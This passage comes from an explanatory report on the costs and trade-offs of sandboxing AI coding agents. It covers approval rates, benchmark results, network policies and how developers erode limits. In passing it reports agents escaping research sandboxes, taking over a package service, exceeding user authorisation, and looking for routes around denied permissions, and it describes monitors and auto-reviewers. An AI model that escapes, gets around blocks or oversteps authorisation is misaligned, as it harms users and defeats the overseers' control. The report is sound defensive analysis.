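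Anthropic initially found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97 per cent, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read some requests more closely than others.

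Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to worry. Anthropic also used the result to argue for its own automated reviewer.

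If the experiment is even roughly right, reducing the number of prompts from 100 to 16 will not make developers good reviewers, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. The sandbox helps mainly by removing the need for anyone to review most commands. The remaining prompts are usually requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, which are the ones developers most need to read.

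*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own behaviour. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

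### Where the work comes back

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability.

Package downloads often fail first. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default, so in the example job `npm install` would fail until the developer allowed network access. Allowing only the package registry may not be enough, because some install scripts download a compiled program from another host.

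Other programs fail because they don't use the proxy. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a prototype that tried to block network access mainly through environment variables, which ordinary programs could ignore. When the proxy is the only route out, those programs stop working, and the developer has to find a replacement or make an exception. If the proxy decrypts traffic, the developer also has to make each language runtime trust the proxy's certificate.

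Isolation can also cut agents off from local services. Anthropic's Claude Cowork at first ran everything in a virtual machine, including local MCP servers. Some of those servers needed to work with programs on the user's computer, such as databases, so they had to run there. Anthropic later moved all local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, which means it no longer isolates them.

Haugland's team rejected virtual machines on macOS because of their start-up delay and memory use. A virtual machine can also fail to start, and in the first version of Cowork this made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside the virtual machine so that Claude could still respond and help with the error. Lighter sandboxes can cause delays too. Wiesen found that setting file permissions on Windows could be slow, depending on how the developer had organised the project folder.

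A separate environment also needs its own copy of everything the job uses. Wiesen's team considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine from Microsoft, but Codex needed the developer's actual project and tools. Using the sandbox would have meant setting these up again inside the virtual machine and arranging a way to pass work in and out. Running several agents multiplies this setup work. For example, users on Cursor's forum have discussed how to create and remove a database for each cloud agent.

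Developers also spend time working out why something failed, because a sandbox refusal often looks like an ordinary error. A missing file might mean that the project is broken or that the sandbox is hiding the file. Agents have the same difficulty. Haugland's team noticed that agents would repeatedly run a blocked command without asking for different permissions.

Isolation also makes monitoring harder for security staff. The software that companies use to monitor employees' computers detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect what happens inside it. Administrators can collect Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

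### Twelve agents under a strict policy

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how restrictions affect agents' performance. It tested 12 agents on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench under three levels of restriction. The strictest level combined a domain allowlist, a mostly read-only file system and an account that could not gain administrator rights. Under it, every agent's success rate fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose by between 16 and 167 per cent.

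Two of the agents show how the effect built up:

| Agent | Restrictions | Tasks solved | Cost of one pass through all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | None | 71.9% | $13.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | No administrator rights | 56.6% | $14.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | Strictest policy | 53.9% | $15.41 |
| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | None | 82.0% | $46.20 |
| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | No administrator rights | 73.0% | $81.59 |
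| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | Strictest policy | 74.9% | $123.49 |

Removing administrator rights caused most or all of the drop in success for both agents. Adding the allowlist and read-only files changed success rates little, but raised Grok 4.5's bill by about half. Each agent tried each task only three times, so small differences, such as Grok 4.5's slight recovery, may be due to chance.

Seven of the 89 tasks had no solution that the strictest policy allowed. For another 32, Davidovich and colleagues had to write new solutions because the benchmark's solutions no longer worked. When agents failed, they mostly ran out of time or produced a wrong answer instead of stopping early, so a developer might not learn about the problem until the end of the job.

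A well-run team would probably lose less than this, because Terminal-Bench normally lets agents act freely in a container, and Davidovich and colleagues did not tell the agents about the limits.

### What nobody has measured

None of these figures shows whether developers get more done with a sandbox. Anthropic and Cursor counted interruptions, and Davidovich and colleagues measured the agent's success and cost but not the developer's time.

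Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). But auto mode uses a second model to review actions and is not a sandbox. Teams that adopted it may also differ from those that didn't, and more pull requests need not mean more useful software.

Asking developers is not a good substitute for measuring how long their work takes. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had sped them up but actually took 19 per cent longer. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, most developers said that agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding.

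Nobody appears to have published a convincing study of how much developer time isolation takes. Such a study would randomly assign developers to different levels of isolation and count all their time, including time spent on configuration and failed commands. It would need to run for months, because an allowlist may take a day to write and then need maintenance for as long as the project lasts.

### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

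*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes the company's arrangements for the coding agents its employees use. These arrangements are separate from the research sandboxes that agents escaped that summer.

| | Runs freely | Needs approval | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands | Work inside the sandbox, and listed harmless commands outside it | Other actions outside the sandbox, and some dangerous commands | Other dangerous commands |
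| Network | Expected destinations, such as OpenAI's own domains and Microsoft's login service | Unfamiliar domains | Listed domains, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin |
| Web search | Pages from OpenAI's cache | Not applicable | Live pages |

The sandbox lets Codex write in the current workspace and in the developer's usual development folder. When Codex needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, the request first goes to a second model, the auto-reviewer, which can approve low-risk actions and riskier ones that the developer has clearly authorised. Other requests go to the developer, who can approve the action once or allow that kind of action for the rest of the session.

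Administrators set requirements that employees cannot override, and can try different settings with different teams. Codex logs each request, approval and network refusal. If OpenAI's security software raises an alert, another agent reads these logs to work out what the employee had asked for, and the security team reviews its analysis. Staff use the same logs to see how often the network rules block or interrupt people and where the rules need adjusting. OpenAI has not published those counts, which would be some of the best available evidence of how much isolation disrupts developers' work.

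The list of harmless commands needs care because a command that changes nothing can still expose a secret. One published example lets Codex read information from Kubernetes, software that manages groups of servers, without approval and outside the sandbox. As written, the rule seems to let Codex read stored passwords if the employee's account has access to them.

### Choosing network access for a team

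Consider a team whose work mostly resembles the example job. The harness runs outside the sandbox, so the agent's commands don't need to reach the model provider. The team has four main choices for those commands:

| Network access | Tasks that work | Maintenance | What the agent can still reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Editing, and tests that use packages already installed | Updating the environment whenever the project needs a new package | No network service |
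| Package mirror | The same, plus installing packages that the mirror supplies | Running and patching the mirror, and adding missing packages | The mirror, and anything it can be made to contact |
| Domain allowlist | The same, plus pushing branches and using approved services | Reviewing requests for new domains and removing old ones | Everything that the listed domains offer |
| Open access | Nearly everything | Very little | The whole internet, and internal systems unless something else blocks them |

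Several products block agents' network access by default. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company chose this over building very detailed allowlists, and the code editor Zed blocks network requests from its agent's terminal. This default works when the agent only edits and tests code, but the sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined suggest that agents often need a package nobody installed beforehand.

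One compromise, as in Cloudflare's example, is to allow downloads first and then cut the network. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a system for running millions of code files this way. During set-up, the code can reach only listed package registries. The system then ends every process from that stage and removes the network before it runs the main program. A malicious install script may still leave a file behind, but any process that later runs it will have no network access. The drawback is that an agent that discovers a missing package halfway through has to start again or ask for another set-up stage.

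A mirror lets the agent install packages at any time, but it must be read-only for agents and able to connect only to the package registries. OpenAI's Artifactory lacked both limits.

Short of open access, an allowlist permits the widest range of work, but it takes more effort to maintain as the team grows. Someone has to request each new service, and the reviewer has to consider everything the service allows.

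For this team, a restricted mirror is probably the best default. The agent can install its package and run the test, and the developer can push the branch, as with Tracekit Box. Jobs that need another service can each have a short allowlist. Open access makes sense only for the few jobs that cannot work without it, and only on a disposable machine with no private data or keys. Even then, an agent can harm people outside that machine, as the AISI incident showed.

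### Costs at the laboratories

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It says it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers also temporarily left their usual work. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer.

Isolation was only part of this work. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and tightened the environments in which its jobs run. It also reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights or customer data, made internal services verify one another's identity, and retired old systems. Anthropic gives no breakdown, so we can't tell how much of the 150 engineers' work went into isolation.

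OpenAI has not quantified its costs. In July, it said it was imposing strict infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it repaired the flaws behind the Hugging Face incident. In August, it said the wider response had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

That response included better monitoring, more alignment training and stronger sandboxes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed down because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of severe cyberattacks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company wanted to be sure it could measure what such models can do and that they met higher standards of alignment, according to Fortune (2026).

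Weak isolation also caused some of the delay. OpenAI had to rebuild a package service that its agents had overloaded and taken over, investigate a break-in at another company, and redesign its network while research was on hold. Building better barriers in May would also have taken time, but perhaps much less.

### How friction wears the limits down

People who find a limit annoying can often remove it. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that approves every Python command lets the agent do almost anything, because the agent can write the program before running it. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypassPermissions mode. Anthropic doesn't say how many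 of those ran inside a container or virtual machine, where the mode is less dangerous.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the user had approved an action whose effect the prompt didn't make clear. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is overall.

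Allowlists grow in a similar way. Suppose a build fails because it needs a file from a host that isn't on the list. The developer could find the exact address, but allowing the provider's whole domain permanently is quicker. The build then works, and nobody has a reason to remove the entry. Months later, an agent that reads a hidden instruction can send data to any customer of that provider, and everyone who uses the list shares that risk.

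Compatibility problems can also lead developers to weaken isolation. In 2025, Anthropic offered a weaker form of its Linux sandbox that could run inside Docker containers without extra privileges. It warned that this option considerably reduced security and was suitable only where something else provided the isolation. A developer who just wants to get rid of an error may turn it on without checking for other isolation.

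### Making the limits easier to live with

Many developers seem willing to accept limits in exchange for fewer interruptions. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

Prepared images, which already contain a project's tools and packages, remove most repeated downloads and give every developer the same environment. They go out of date, so a team should rebuild them automatically whenever the project's list of packages changes. They work best alongside a mirror that supplies anything missing.

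With a central policy, one group solves each compatibility problem once, and a tired developer can't switch off the protection. This works only if the group answers quickly, because people will look for another way to run the agent if a request to allow a new domain takes a week. OpenAI's practice of testing settings on one team at a time should help, because administrators can see what a rule breaks before it applies to everyone.

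Clear refusal messages take little effort to add and seem to work well. Haugland's team changed Cursor's error messages to name the limit that had caused the failure and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more permission. Agents then recovered much better, and scores on the company's own benchmark improved, though Haugland gives no figures. The wording matters because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, agents normally look for another route when they are denied permission. Anthropic's auto mode therefore tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks a person.

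Temporary grants keep exceptions from becoming permanent. Codex's session approvals are a simple version, though a session can last for days. For longer exceptions, the policy should record who asked, why, and when the permission expires. If several teams keep renewing the same exception, it probably belongs in the standard policy. Administrators can also check the logs for exceptions that nobody has used and remove them.

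Automated reviewers reduce friction further. In Anthropic's tests, its reviewer, auto mode, blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, work across several repositories used to stall on requests for folder access and now runs without interruption. But auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Like other checks on tool calls, it also cannot follow what an install script does, so it is a good replacement for a person clicking "approve" but not for the sandbox.

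Teams can also save the strictest isolation for the jobs that most need it. An agent that edits familiar code could run in a process sandbox on the developer's computer, while one that opens a stranger's repository or works unattended overnight runs in a disposable virtual machine. Most of the day's work then avoids the delays and duplicated set-up. But people have to judge the risk before the job starts. The example job looks like routine maintenance, and the developer has no reason to suspect the hidden instruction or the package. The default therefore has to keep keys out of the agent's reach and block unknown destinations even for work that seems safe.
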